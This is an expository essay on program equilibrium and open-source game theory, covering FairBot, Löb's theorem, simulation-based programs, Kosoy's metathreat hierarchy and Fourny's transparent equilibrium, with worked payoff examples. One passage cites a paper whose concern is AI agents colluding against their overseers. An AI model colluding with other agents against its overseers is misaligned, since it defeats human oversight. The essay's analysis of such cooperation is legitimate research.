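CliqueBot also has a more practical defect. Two programmers who both want to cooperate will fail if one adds a space to the code. Barasz and colleagues therefore study a program called FairBot, which responds to what the opponent does rather than how its code is written. FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can express statements about programs and proofs.

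When FairBot meets FairBot, both proof searches succeed, even though each seems to depend on the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, then it also proves S. This is surprising because the system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

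Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a proof of S exists. It can easily be turned into a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, and another that the second does.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and would therefore cooperate, which makes S true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can carry them out. It therefore proves "if S is provable, then S is true".
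4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves S.
5. So the proofs exist, both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. Real programs must stop searching for proofs at some point, but the argument still works if the limit on proof length is high enough. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that FairBots need not be copies, because they reason about each other's behaviour rather than syntax. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or use somewhat different proof systems.

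If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots are in program equilibrium because if either player switches to a program that defects, the other player's FairBot will defect too.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their PrudentBot has a second condition for cooperating: it must also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this test, so PrudentBot defects against it, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The second proof requires a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, because proving that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector means proving that FairBot's search for a proof fails. PrudentBot is progress on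 how to play against those who follow another theory, at least where the right response is clear.

### Programs that run each other

Proofs about a program can be hard to find if the program is, say, a large neural network. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that runs its opponent instead of searching for proofs about it. With a small probability ε, the program simply cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates without starting a new one. Each earlier run then copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

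Suppose Row submits a program that defects with probability d against Column's copying program. Column's program runs Row's program with fresh random numbers, so Column defects with probability (1 − ε)d, independently of what Row does in the real game. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's average payoff is 2 + d − 2(1 − ε)d. If ε is at most 1/2, this never exceeds 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

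In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row can do better by sometimes defecting than by always cooperating, because Row gains 4 by defecting on a cooperator but loses only 3 when Column alone defects. If Row defects with probability d and ε is close to 0, Row's average payoff is about 2 + d − 3d². This is largest at d = 1/6, where Row gets about 2.08, compared with 2 for always cooperating. CliqueBot would detect the change in Row's code, but a program that takes a single sample of Row's behaviour usually finds cooperation.

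Cooper and colleagues study which outcomes programs of this type can reach. Their version first draws a random number of imaginary past rounds, then runs all the programs through those rounds and responds to the whole history. If the programs share a source of randomness, this version can sustain any feasible payoffs above the security levels, including averages that players can reach only by using a common coin. Without shared randomness, it can't sustain mutual cooperation in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, because Row's gain of 4 exceeds the loss of 3, which their general condition rules out.

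Taking more samples can help. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a player has $3 and may keep it or send it to a second player, who receives double. The second player may keep all $6 or return $4. They sustain the outcome where the first player sends the money and the second returns $4. The first player's program runs the second player's program twice and sends the money only if both runs return $4.

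The same idea restores cooperation in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Row's program cooperates outright half the time, and otherwise runs Column's program once and copies the result. Column's program cooperates outright a quarter of the time, and otherwise runs Row's program twice and cooperates only if both runs cooperate. Each run of Row's program leads on average to 0.75 further runs of it, so the process ends with probability 1. If Row defects with probability d, Row's average payoff falls by at least d/2. If Column does so, Column's average payoff falls by exactly d/2. Neither has a reason to defect, but Column's program has to check Row's more closely than Row's checks Column's, because Row has the stronger temptation to defect.

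Even so, programs that run each other have limits. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates who can share 30 gold pieces equally if they all cooperate. Each would get more than they could guarantee alone, but without shared randomness, no programs of this type can sustain the equal split for certain, because a pirate can defect in a way that the others notice too rarely to deter.

### The target has to come from somewhere

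These programs make cooperation much less fragile, but they don't help decide which outcome the players should aim for. FairBot's code contains the word "cooperate", and in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma everybody knows which outcome that means. The unequal meeting game has no such move, so a programmer has to write either "go to A if the other provably goes to A" or the same rule for B, and add a punishment for when the proof search fails.

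By the same argument from Löb's theorem, two programs that both aim at A will meet there, and likewise for B. If Row's program aims at A and Column's at B, both proof searches fail. Column's program is never certain to go to A, so no proof that it will can exist, and the same is true of Row's program and B. Both players then use their punishments and get (2/3, 1/2), as they did with the exact-copy programs.

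The unequal Prisoner's Dilemma has a move called "cooperate", but that doesn't determine which outcome the programs reach either. Suppose Column's program cooperates if it can prove that Row's cooperates with probability 1/2, and Row's cooperates with probability 1/2 if it can prove that Column's cooperates for certain. Each defects if it finds no proof. By Löb's theorem, as before, both programs find their proofs, and the payoffs are (4, 1/2). Neither player gains by switching programs, and the logic doesn't favour (2, 2) over this result.

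Logic does not even favour cooperation in general. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that two programs defect against each other if each cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Löb's theorem makes their search for a proof of defection succeed, just as it makes FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation succeed. The outcome depends on which statement the programmer chose to have the program try to prove.

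Programs that run each other have the same gap. Oesterheld turns strategies for a repeated game into programs for a single play, and Cooper and colleagues give their program a policy for responding to imagined rounds. In both cases, somebody must first choose the strategy, and with it the outcome. Programs could renegotiate when their targets clash, but they would need a rule for what to propose.

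### Whether recent work selects an outcome

Recent papers often call this field open-source game theory. Several add a process by which players arrive at their programs, and this process could in principle select one of the many equilibria.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, examine how language models perform when they can see both players' code. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the usual symmetric payoffs, 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, so it doesn't test how the models would divide unequal gains. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, have a language model repeatedly rewrite each agent's program as a best response to the other's. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together. But this process can stop at any equilibrium.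 If both programs in the unequal meeting game already go to A, rewriting either one alone won't improve its payoff, and the same is true at B, so where the process stops would depend on where it started.

Duclaux and colleagues come closer to a theory of selection. They take eight programs, including a version of FairBot with limited proof length, and work out what each does against each of the others. They use the payoffs of the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, with Row's 6 lowered to 3 to make the game symmetric. The equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, the players always cooperate and get 2 each; in the second, they always defect and get 0; and the third is a single symmetric equilibrium in which they mix several programs and average 3/2 each.

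They then simulate a population in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. With the eight programs, every random starting population they tried reached full cooperation, and in a variant with ten programs, 97.5% did. This is good evidence that such a process can avoid mutual defection, at least with programs like these. The paper treats this result as a warning, because its concern is AI agents that collude against their overseers.

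Selection was easy here, however, because both players prefer 2 to 3/2 and 3/2 to 0, so they rank the three groups in the same order. In the unequal games, the players rank the efficient outcomes differently. None of the eight programs is designed to reach an unequal split. If somebody added programs that were, the result would probably depend on which ones they added and how common each was at the start.

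*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with numbers. Each player chooses a number, and the probability that a player cooperates rises with their own number and with the other player's. The strength of the second effect, called the coupling and written γ, measures how much one player's behaviour responds to the other's inner workings. Each player then adjusts their number in small steps, in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

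Todorov and colleagues prove that, when both players start out about equally likely to cooperate or defect, they move towards cooperation if γ is above a threshold and towards defection if it is below. For a symmetric game, the threshold is (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, P = 1, T = 3 and S = 0, the threshold is 1/2.

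They leave unequal versions of the model to future work, but one can apply the same calculation to each player separately. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is 5/9 for Row and 1/3 for Column. A coupling γ above 5/9 starts both players towards cooperation, while one between the two thresholds starts Column towards cooperation and Row towards defection. The process therefore favours a direction, but the modeller sets it by choosing γ. In the unequal meeting game, with "choose A" in place of "cooperate", the modeller lacks even that control, because Row's first step is towards A and Column's is towards B for every value of γ.

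## Kosoy's metathreat equilibrium for self-modifying players

If programs that read each other can sustain almost any outcome, one remedy is to limit what they may react to. Kosoy's proposed metathreat equilibrium, which grew out of her discussions with a colleague, does this.

### Players that rewrite themselves

The proposal starts from causal decision theory (CDT), whose followers defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a follower can change its own program before a transparent game, CDT itself can recommend the change, because the opponent will read the new program and may respond to it, which gives the change causal effects. Kosoy therefore expects CDT's followers to turn themselves into something better if they can. In Newcomb's problem, a follower that can rewrite itself before the predictor inspects it will become a player who takes one box. Rewriting itself after the inspection doesn't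 help, because the predictor has already decided what to put in the closed box.

Kosoy models the idea as a "self-modification game", which is the program game with a time limit. Each program is a string of t bits that runs for t steps and may toss coins. Because this is a program game, its Nash equilibria include far too many outcomes.

Requiring equilibria to survive small mistakes might remove the bad ones. Two unconditional defectors seem fragile, because a program that cooperates only with its copies does as well as they do against a defector, and better against one of its copies. Kosoy believes that her stability test, described below, excludes the two defectors.

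But the test does not exclude programs that cooperate with their copies only with probability p and defect against everyone else. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to any other kind of program loses at least p. When p is above 0, rare mistakes by the opponent don't make up for this loss, so the equilibrium is stable. With p = 0.01, two players who could have had 2 each may therefore be stuck at 1.01.

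Kosoy describes these programs as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to defect against anyone who does not cooperate with probability exactly p. The second is to defect against anyone who does not make the first threat, the third is to defect against anyone who does not make the second, and so on. A program makes all these threats at once by comparing its opponent's code with its own. If the tower stopped at some level, nothing would punish a player for leaving out the highest threat. Without that threat, nothing would punish leaving out the one below it, and so on down to the first.

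Her solution has two parts: a stability test, and a hierarchy of games in which the tower has to stop.

### Thermodynamic equilibrium

In a thermodynamic equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but never choose any action with probability 0. If U(a) is a player's expected utility from action a, given how the others play, then the player chooses a with probability

exp(U(a)/T) / Z

where T is the player's temperature and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each player may have a different temperature. Another way to state the condition is that each player maximises expected utility plus T times the entropy of their own strategy, which measures how evenly the strategy spreads its probability.

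In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where players don't read any programs, defecting is always better by 1, so the odds of defecting at temperature T are e^(1/T) to 1. A player defects about 73% of the time at temperature 1 and about 99.3% at temperature 0.2, and the probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls towards 0. A thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature is the limit of a sequence of equilibria as every player's temperature goes to 0. Standard theorems show that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

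Economists already knew this idea as quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, used it to model the noisy choices of people in experiments, and showed that as the noise disappears, the equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria. Kosoy instead uses it because she thinks a player could reach such an equilibrium by modelling the other players as part of its environment and solving a single-player problem. Followers of CDT were already known to reach Nash equilibria in this way if they have a "reflective oracle", a device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. She expected adding noise to their choices to be straightforward.

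### Which mistakes should count

Reinhard Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, from 1975, is an older game-theoretic test for stability against mistakes. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes it as the limit of equilibria in perturbed games where every action has some positive probability. A player's strategy must remain a best response while the others make rare mistakes whose probability shrinks toward zero.

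This test is weak because an equilibrium can pass it by surviving just one pattern of mistakes. Two unconditional defectors pass if we assume that a player who fails to submit a defector is most likely to submit a program that rewards defectors and punishes everybody else. That is a strange mistake to expect, but Selten's definition allows it. Kosoy wanted lower-utility mistakes to be far less likely than higher-utility ones, and the exponential formula makes them so.

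Roger Myerson introduced a similar condition in 1978. His proper equilibrium is the limit, as ε goes to 0, of strategies in which a player chooses a worse action at most ε times as often as a better one. Paul Christiano, one of FairBot's inventors, asked in a comment whether thermodynamic equilibria differ meaningfully from proper ones. Kosoy replied that they plausibly do not at zero temperature. She thought her condition was more restrictive above zero, though perhaps not in a way that mattered. She added that her definition extends naturally to games with infinitely many strategies.

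The two do differ at zero temperature. Velez and Brown (2018) point out in *Empirical equilibrium* that limits of this exponential rule can include weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Perfect and proper equilibria exclude such actions.

A small game shows how this happens. Suppose Column gets 1 more from Left than from Right, whatever Row does. Row gets the same payoff from Up and Down if Column chooses Left, but 1 more from Up if Column chooses Right. Row therefore always chooses Up in a perfect equilibrium. If both players have temperature T, Column chooses Right with probability of about e^(-1/T), which is also Row's average gain from choosing Up. Row's odds of choosing Up over Down are then about exp(e^(-1/T)/T) to 1. At temperature 0.1 the odds are already 1.0005 to 1, and they become even in the limit because the probability that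 Column chooses Right falls to zero faster than T does.

This also refutes a claim in Kosoy's post that every thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature is a trembling-hand equilibrium. Keeping dominated actions may be an advantage in a description of human behaviour. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, cite auction experiments in which people chose their dominant strategy less than 30% of the time. It is less clear why ideal players should ignore a precaution that has no downside.

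### A hierarchy of responses

The second part of the proposal limits what a program can react to. Level 0 of the metathreat hierarchy is the original game. At level 1, a player chooses a rule for responding to the other player's action, such as "cooperate if the other cooperates, otherwise defect". At level 2, a player chooses a rule that selects a level 1 rule in response to the other player's level 1 rule, and higher levels continue this pattern. A level 1 rule's response can't depend on whether the opponent uses the same rule, so no level 1 rule corresponds to the program that cooperates with its copies with probability p.

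Since each player responds to the other, the definition needs a way to determine what they do. Kosoy imagines a process in which each rule repeatedly responds to the other player's latest action. The payoffs of two level 1 rules are the average payoffs in this process once its probabilities have settled. At level 2, the process runs over pairs of level 1 rules, and each pair has its own average payoffs.

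The probabilities might not settle to a unique result. If both players copy each other exactly, they will cooperate for ever if both start by cooperating and defect for ever if both start by defecting. To prevent this, each rule must have at least one response that it gives with positive probability whatever the other player does. The players randomise with m coin tosses, so the smallest positive probability is 2^(-m). This requirement excludes exact copying but allows a rule that always answers C with C and answers D with C with probability 2^(-m).

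A level k metathreat equilibrium is an outcome of the original game that we obtain in three steps. First we find a thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature for the level k game. Then we work down the levels to find how often the players choose each pair of actions. Finally we let m grow without limit. The same standard theorems guarantee at least one such outcome for every game and level. The definition does not depend on the units of utility, because multiplying a player's payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing that player's temperature by ten, and the temperatures may approach 0 at different rates.

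Nigel Howard had already used a hierarchy of responses to responses in *Prisoner's dilemma: The solution by general metagames* (1976). He showed that cooperation is an equilibrium once the hierarchy is complete, but he presented this as a description of the game, not as advice to the players.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma at level 1

Suppose both players use the rule just described. Let x be the probability that Row cooperates, y the probability that Column does, and δ the small probability 2^(-m). Row cooperates whenever Column does, and also a fraction δ of the times Column defects. The same is true for Column, so

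x = y + δ(1 − y)

y = x + δ(1 − x)

Subtracting each side from 1 gives 1 − x = (1 − δ)(1 − y) and 1 − y = (1 − δ)(1 − x). Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = (1 − δ)²(1 − x). Since (1 − δ)² is less than 1, 1 − x must be 0, so both players cooperate with certainty. This happens because a little forgiveness brings them out of mutual defection, while nothing takes them out of mutual cooperation.

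Neither player gains by changing their rule. Column's rule responds to a defecting Row just as Oesterheld's copying program does, with δ in place of ε. So with the ordinary payoffs, Row again gets less than 2 by defecting if δ is less than 1/2.

This proves that the two rules are a Nash equilibrium at level 1. Two rules that always defect are also a Nash equilibrium, so the stability test is still needed. Kosoy wrote, without giving a proof, that she believed the cooperating rules are the only thermodynamic equilibrium at zero temperature when m is large. This would make mutual cooperation the only level 1 outcome.

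With her definition, this pair of rules fails the test. If Column always answers C with C, then Row gets 2 from every permitted rule that also answers C with C, however it answers D, because the players end up never defecting. Only Column's mistakes could give Row a reason to prefer the least forgiving of these rules. As in the game with Up and Down, those mistakes become rare too quickly to matter if the temperatures are equal, so Row gives all these rules the same weight. If the temperatures differ, at least the player with the higher temperature weights such rules equally.

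With many coin tosses, most of these rules are far more forgiving and respond to D by cooperating about half the time. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defects against such a rule gets 3 half the time and 1 half the time, which averages to 2, the same as for cooperating. Mutual cooperation may still survive in the limit, but showing this would take a different argument from the one the post suggests.

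Myerson's condition would repair this step. When both players use the least forgiving rule, the way of defecting that loses Column the least payoff is to defect with probability δ after C and never after D. Row does best against that mistake by forgiving as little as possible, so the original pair of rules satisfies the condition. This argument doesn't show whether any other pair also satisfies it.

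### What happens when the players are unequal

Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, asked whether mutual cooperation would remain the only level 1 equilibrium if the payoffs were asymmetric but each player still ranked the four outcomes in the same order. Kosoy replied that this depends on the sizes of the payoffs, because the cooperating rules stop being an equilibrium if mutual cooperation pays less than the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get.

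A player who defects slightly more often against a copying rule causes the other to defect slightly more often too. The two rarely defect at the same time, so the player is sometimes the lone defector and sometimes the lone cooperator. If the average payoff from these two outcomes is higher than the payoff from mutual cooperation, the player gains by defecting a little.

In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets 2 from mutual cooperation, while the two mixed outcomes give it 6 and -1, an average of 2.5. Column also gets 2 from mutual cooperation, but its mixed outcomes average 1. When δ is close to 0, Row does best by defecting one time in six, as it did against a program that copies a single simulated move. If Column defects with probability d against the same kind of rule, its payoff is about 2 − 2d, so Column does best by cooperating.

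Column cannot fix this with a different level 1 rule. Under any rule that leads to mutual cooperation, Column must always answer C with C. Row can then cooperate with probability 5/6 whatever Column does, and Column will cooperate at least 5/6 of the time. Row's expected payoff is then at least 25/12, or about 2.08. Mutual cooperation is therefore not a level 1 metathreat equilibrium of this game.

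The other efficient outcomes also fail. In each of them, one player always cooperates and the other sometimes defects. Suppose Row always cooperates. If Column sometimes cooperates, Row's rule must be to play C in response to both C and D, so Column would do better by always defecting. But if Column always defects, Row gets -1 and could guarantee 0 by defecting. The same argument applies with the roles reversed. It also extends to players who randomise over their rules, and to the limit as m grows.

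So no level 1 metathreat equilibrium of the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto-efficient. This holds under both Kosoy's stability test and Myerson's, because the argument requires only that the rules form a Nash equilibrium. Some level 1 equilibrium must exist, and it gives each player at least 0, but the existence theorem does not identify it.

The hierarchy has a different problem in the unequal meeting game, where it does not select a meeting place. With Myerson's condition, two players who always go to A are in equilibrium at level 1, and so are two players who always go to B. If Column goes to A except for very rare mistakes, Row has no reason to answer an occasional B with B, because Column's next move will almost certainly be A. The same reasoning applies at B. Row prefers the first equilibrium and Column the second.

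Noisy choice can be used to select one. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that, in all but exceptional games, their model picks out a single Nash equilibrium. The method starts at a very high temperature, where players choose almost at random, and follows the equilibrium continuously as the temperature falls. If the players of the unequal meeting game choose places directly and always have the same temperature, the method leads them to A. But if we multiply Column's payoffs by ten, it leads them to B. Giving both players the same temperature amounts to comparing their units of utility. Kosoy's definition avoids this comparison by letting the temperatures vary separately, but it therefore can't select an equilibrium this way.

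### The open questions and later work

Kosoy listed four questions for further research:

- Do the equilibria stop changing once the level is high enough?
- Are they always Pareto-efficient at high levels, or even at every level above 0?
- What do the rules look like in the Prisoner's Dilemma above level 1?
- Would it matter if the players could share random bits?

The unequal Prisoner's Dilemma partly answers the second question by showing that efficiency fails at level 1. Higher levels might do better. At level 2, Column's rule can respond to Row's whole level 1 rule, so it can distinguish a Row that always answers C with C from one that plans to defect one time in six. This removes the obstacle that prevented mutual cooperation at level 1. But the ability to punish a rule for being different also let programs sustain inefficient outcomes, so there is no obvious reason why only efficient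 equilibria should remain.

On the fourth question, Kosoy thought that higher levels could probably replace shared random bits. This is plausible. When two players have fixed level 1 rules, their final actions are statistically independent. But at level 2, the process produces different pairs of level 1 rules at different times, and each pair may lead to different actions. The actions can then be correlated overall, as if the players had flipped a shared coin.

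Diffractor's later forum post, *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, compares the metathreat hierarchy with a simpler one, in which a player one level above the opponent predicts how the opponent will respond and exploits it. The simpler hierarchy gives a definite result when the players' levels differ, but not when they are equal. The metathreat hierarchy handles equal players and also extends more easily to games with several players. Beyond that, Diffractor writes, "fairly little is known about it".

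*My take on higher-order game theory*, by the forum writer Nisan, develops the metathreat approach and shows how much a player can gain from having a higher level than its opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the higher-level player commits to cooperating 51% as often as the opponent. The opponent's best response is to cooperate always, so the first player cooperates 51% of the time. This outcome is efficient but very one-sided. With the ordinary payoffs, the first player gets 2.49 and the opponent gets 1.02, barely more than the 1 it could guarantee itself by defecting.

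In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row could do the same by cooperating slightly more than one third as often as Column. Column would again always cooperate, and the payoffs would be close to (14/3, 0), the best outcome for Row that gives both players at least their security levels. Column cannot reverse the result by committing to cooperate a fixed fraction as often as Row. If Column cooperates t times as often as Row, and Row cooperates with probability x, Row's payoff is 6tx − x − 3tx². For every t from 0 to 1, this is highest at some x below 1, so Row always defects with positive probability.

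For two players at the same level, Nisan promised a future post with a second-order player that responds optimally to every first-order player and reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome against itself. Nisan gave no construction or proof in the original post, and did not say which efficient outcome two such players would reach in an unequal game.

Kosoy sketched a two-stage decision theory that a player could use to put the equilibrium into practice at level 1. In the first stage, the player estimates its expected utility conditional on adopting each rule, then chooses a rule with the probabilities that a thermodynamic equilibrium requires. In the second, it uses enough extra computation to know which rule its opponent chose, predicts the opponent's action, and responds as its own rule prescribes. She conceded that this was not entirely natural, because the player must already know which parts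 of the world are its opponent's actions. In her later work on games, she studied players that learn over many rounds.

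## Fourny's extension of superrationality to unequal games

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) has players choose moves, rather than ways of responding as in Kosoy's hierarchy, but changes what a player assumes would have happened if it had chosen differently. Fourny's solution, the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, gives mutual cooperation in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, where level 1 of Kosoy's hierarchy has no efficient outcome. This equilibrium gives no answer in the unequal meeting game.

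### What would have happened otherwise

The test for a Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player had chosen another move, the others would have kept theirs. Fourny assumes instead that in every possible world (every way the game could have gone), the players are rational and predict one another correctly. If Row had chosen differently, Column would have foreseen it, and both would still have acted rationally.

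Row's move does not cause Column's prediction, but if the move had been different, the prediction would have been too. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy had worked out these assumptions earlier for Newcomb's problem. There, a follower of CDT asks what would happen if it chose otherwise, and treats the contents of the closed box as fixed. Fourny's player asks the same question but answers that the predictor would have been right then too, so it takes one box. A follower of EDT also takes one box, but reasons only from the probability of the contents given the choice.

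### The elimination procedure

These assumptions lead to a procedure for crossing outcomes off the payoff table:

1. For each player, find the worst payoff that each move could bring, and take the highest of these as the player's threshold. In the first round, this is the security level without random strategies.
2. Remove every outcome that gives any player less than their threshold.
3. Recompute the thresholds using only the remaining outcomes, ignoring any move that has none left.
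4. Repeat until no more outcomes can be removed.

If one outcome remains, it is the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium. If none remains, the game does not have one.

Fourny gives this example, with new names here for the moves:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row's worst payoffs are 1 from Top, 0 from Middle and 5 from Bottom, so Row's threshold is 5. Column's worst payoffs are 0, 2 and 3, so Column's threshold is 3. Only the outcomes (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6) meet both thresholds.

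In the second round, Top guarantees Row a payoff of 6, because (6, 8) is the only outcome left in that row. Bottom still guarantees only 5, so Row's threshold rises to 6. Left now guarantees Column a payoff of 8, more than Centre or Right, so Column's threshold is now 8. Only (6, 8) meets both thresholds.

The only Nash equilibrium is (5, 6), which is worse for both players than (6, 8). Bottom gives Row a higher payoff than Top whatever Column does, so Row must give up a dominant move to reach (6, 8), as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

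### The two test games

In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees each player 0, so the first round removes the two outcomes where only one player defects. That leaves (2, 2) and (0, 0). Cooperating now guarantees each player 2, so the second round removes (0, 0) and leaves mutual cooperation.

Here is the reasoning behind these steps for Row:

- Suppose Row cooperates, foreseeing that Column will defect. Row gets -1 but could have had at least 0 by defecting, so Row is not rational. This rules out the outcome (-1, 3), and the same argument for Column rules out (6, -1).
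- Suppose both defect. If Row had cooperated, Row would still have been rational and would still have foreseen the result. The result could not have been (-1, 3), so it would have been (2, 2). Row should therefore have cooperated.
- Suppose both cooperate. If Row had defected, the result could not have been (6, -1), because Column would not have been rational. It would have been (0, 0), so Row was right to cooperate.

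The second step is the strangest because Row's own rationality determines what Column would have done. If Row had cooperated, Column would have cooperated too, because otherwise Row would have been irrational.

The unequal meeting game takes three rounds:

| Round | Thresholds (Row, Column) | Outcomes removed | Outcomes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | (-1, -1) | (4, 1), (0, 0), (1, 2) |
| 2 | 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 1), (1, 2) |
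| 3 | 4, 2 | (4, 1), (1, 2) | None |

By the third round, Row can guarantee a payoff of 4 by choosing A, and Column can guarantee a payoff of 2 by choosing B. No outcome gives both players that much, so both outcomes where they meet are eliminated and the game has no equilibrium of this type.

### Why at most one outcome survives

Fourny assumes that no player is indifferent between two outcomes. If a round starts with at least two outcomes, some player still has at least two possible moves. Any two of these moves have different worst payoffs, because there are no ties. The player's threshold is at least as high as the better of the two payoffs, so the procedure removes the outcome that gives the player the worse one. It therefore keeps removing outcomes until one or none is left.

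The equilibrium is efficient because it is unique. If another outcome were better than the equilibrium for one player and worse for none, it would meet every threshold that the equilibrium meets and so would also survive, but only one outcome can survive.

A reader in an online discussion of Fourny's work suspected that the procedure could still return a poor compromise when each player has a different favourite. The reader gave a 3-by-3 game with (9, 6) and (6, 9) as the favourites and (5, 5) as the compromise. All three outcomes survive the first round, but the second-round thresholds are (9, 9), which none of them meets, so the procedure returns no answer rather than the inefficient (5, 5).

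In a symmetric game, both players must choose the same move in equilibrium, because otherwise swapping the players would produce a second equilibrium. The equilibrium is also efficient, so it must be the best outcome in which both players choose the same move, which is the one Hofstadter's rule selects.

However, Hofstadter's rule sometimes gives an answer when Fourny's procedure does not. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Under Hofstadter's rule, both swerve. Fourny's first round removes (0, 0), after which going straight seems to guarantee each driver 3, but no outcome gives both that much.

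### What the procedure ignores

The procedure does not handle ties or random strategies, and it ignores the sizes of payoffs. Fourny suggests breaking ties by adding a little noise to the payoffs, but the noise can determine the result. Suppose two players each like two meeting places equally. The procedure selects the first place if the noise makes both players prefer it, but selects nothing if the noise makes them prefer different places.

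Leaving out random strategies can cost a player their security level, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

The first thresholds are (1, 1), which leave only the two outcomes in the bottom row. Column prefers (1, 2), so that is the equilibrium. But Row could guarantee an average of 1.5 by choosing Up with probability 1/4. This guarantee fails if Column can foresee which row Row's randomization will select, and Fourny's assumptions would imply that Column can. If Column can foresee only the probabilities, the equilibrium gives Row less than its security level in mixed strategies.

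Only the order of each player's payoffs matters, so the answer does not depend on the units of utility. But it also stays the same however large the differences between payoffs are. If we raise Row's payoff for defecting alone in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma from 6 to 600, the answer is still (2, 2). With a shared coin, the players could let Row defect alone a quarter of the time and Column defect alone the rest of the time. Column would still average 2, while Row would average 149.25. Fourny's proof of efficiency compares the answer only with the outcomes in the table, not with lotteries over them.

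### Is silence in the meeting game a defect?

Games without an equilibrium are common. In a 2020 revision, Fourny drew 204.8 million random 3-by-3 games and found that about 137 million had an equilibrium. He argues that the framework is still informative about the rest, because it shows that no outcome is compatible with its assumptions.

The procedure can't choose between A and B because the players' rankings are symmetric. Row ranks meeting at A first, meeting at B second, each player being alone at their own favourite place third, and each being alone at the other's favourite last. Column's ranking is the same except that the first two are reversed, so the players are in the same position once we rename the moves "own favourite" and "other's favourite". A rule that uses only rankings and treats the players alike therefore can't select just one of the meetings. If it selects a single outcome,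 it must be one in which the players miss each other.

So Fourny's theory is right to give no answer, since it uses only the players' rankings of the outcomes. But reasoning from more information might still settle the matter. The payoffs also show how strongly each player prefers one place to the other, relative to how strongly they prefer meeting to missing each other. Bargaining theory can use this without comparing the two players' units.

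A shared coin also offers a compromise, but adding it to the game does not help Fourny's procedure. Suppose each player has a third move, "follow the coin", and the coin picks A 55% of the time to avoid ties. If both follow it, they average (2.65, 1.45). After two rounds, only this outcome and (4, 1) are left. Row can then guarantee 4 by choosing A, and Column can guarantee 1.45 by following the coin, so the third round removes both outcomes.

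The proposal is therefore incomplete as an account of what a decision theory should achieve. Two transparent players in the meeting game still have to go somewhere, and learning that Fourny's assumptions cannot all hold does not help them choose where.

The unequal Prisoner's Dilemma is also symmetric by rankings, so the procedure treats it like the ordinary one. The procedure's success there shows that it can ignore differences in payoff size. To see how it handles players whose rankings differ, we need a game like Fourny's 3-by-3 example.

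### When the players' rankings differ

Another of Fourny's games casts doubt on the reasoning:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 4 |
| Middle | 4, 5 | 6, 8 | 7, 9 |
| Bottom | 5, 6 | 8, 3 | 9, 7 |

Bottom is Row's best move whatever Column does, and Right is Column's best reply to it. The resulting Nash equilibrium, (9, 7), is already efficient, but the procedure selects (7, 9). The first round's thresholds are (5, 4), which leave (6, 8), (7, 9), (5, 6) and (9, 7). The second round's thresholds are (6, 8), which leave (6, 8) and (7, 9). Column prefers (7, 9), so the third round removes (6, 8).

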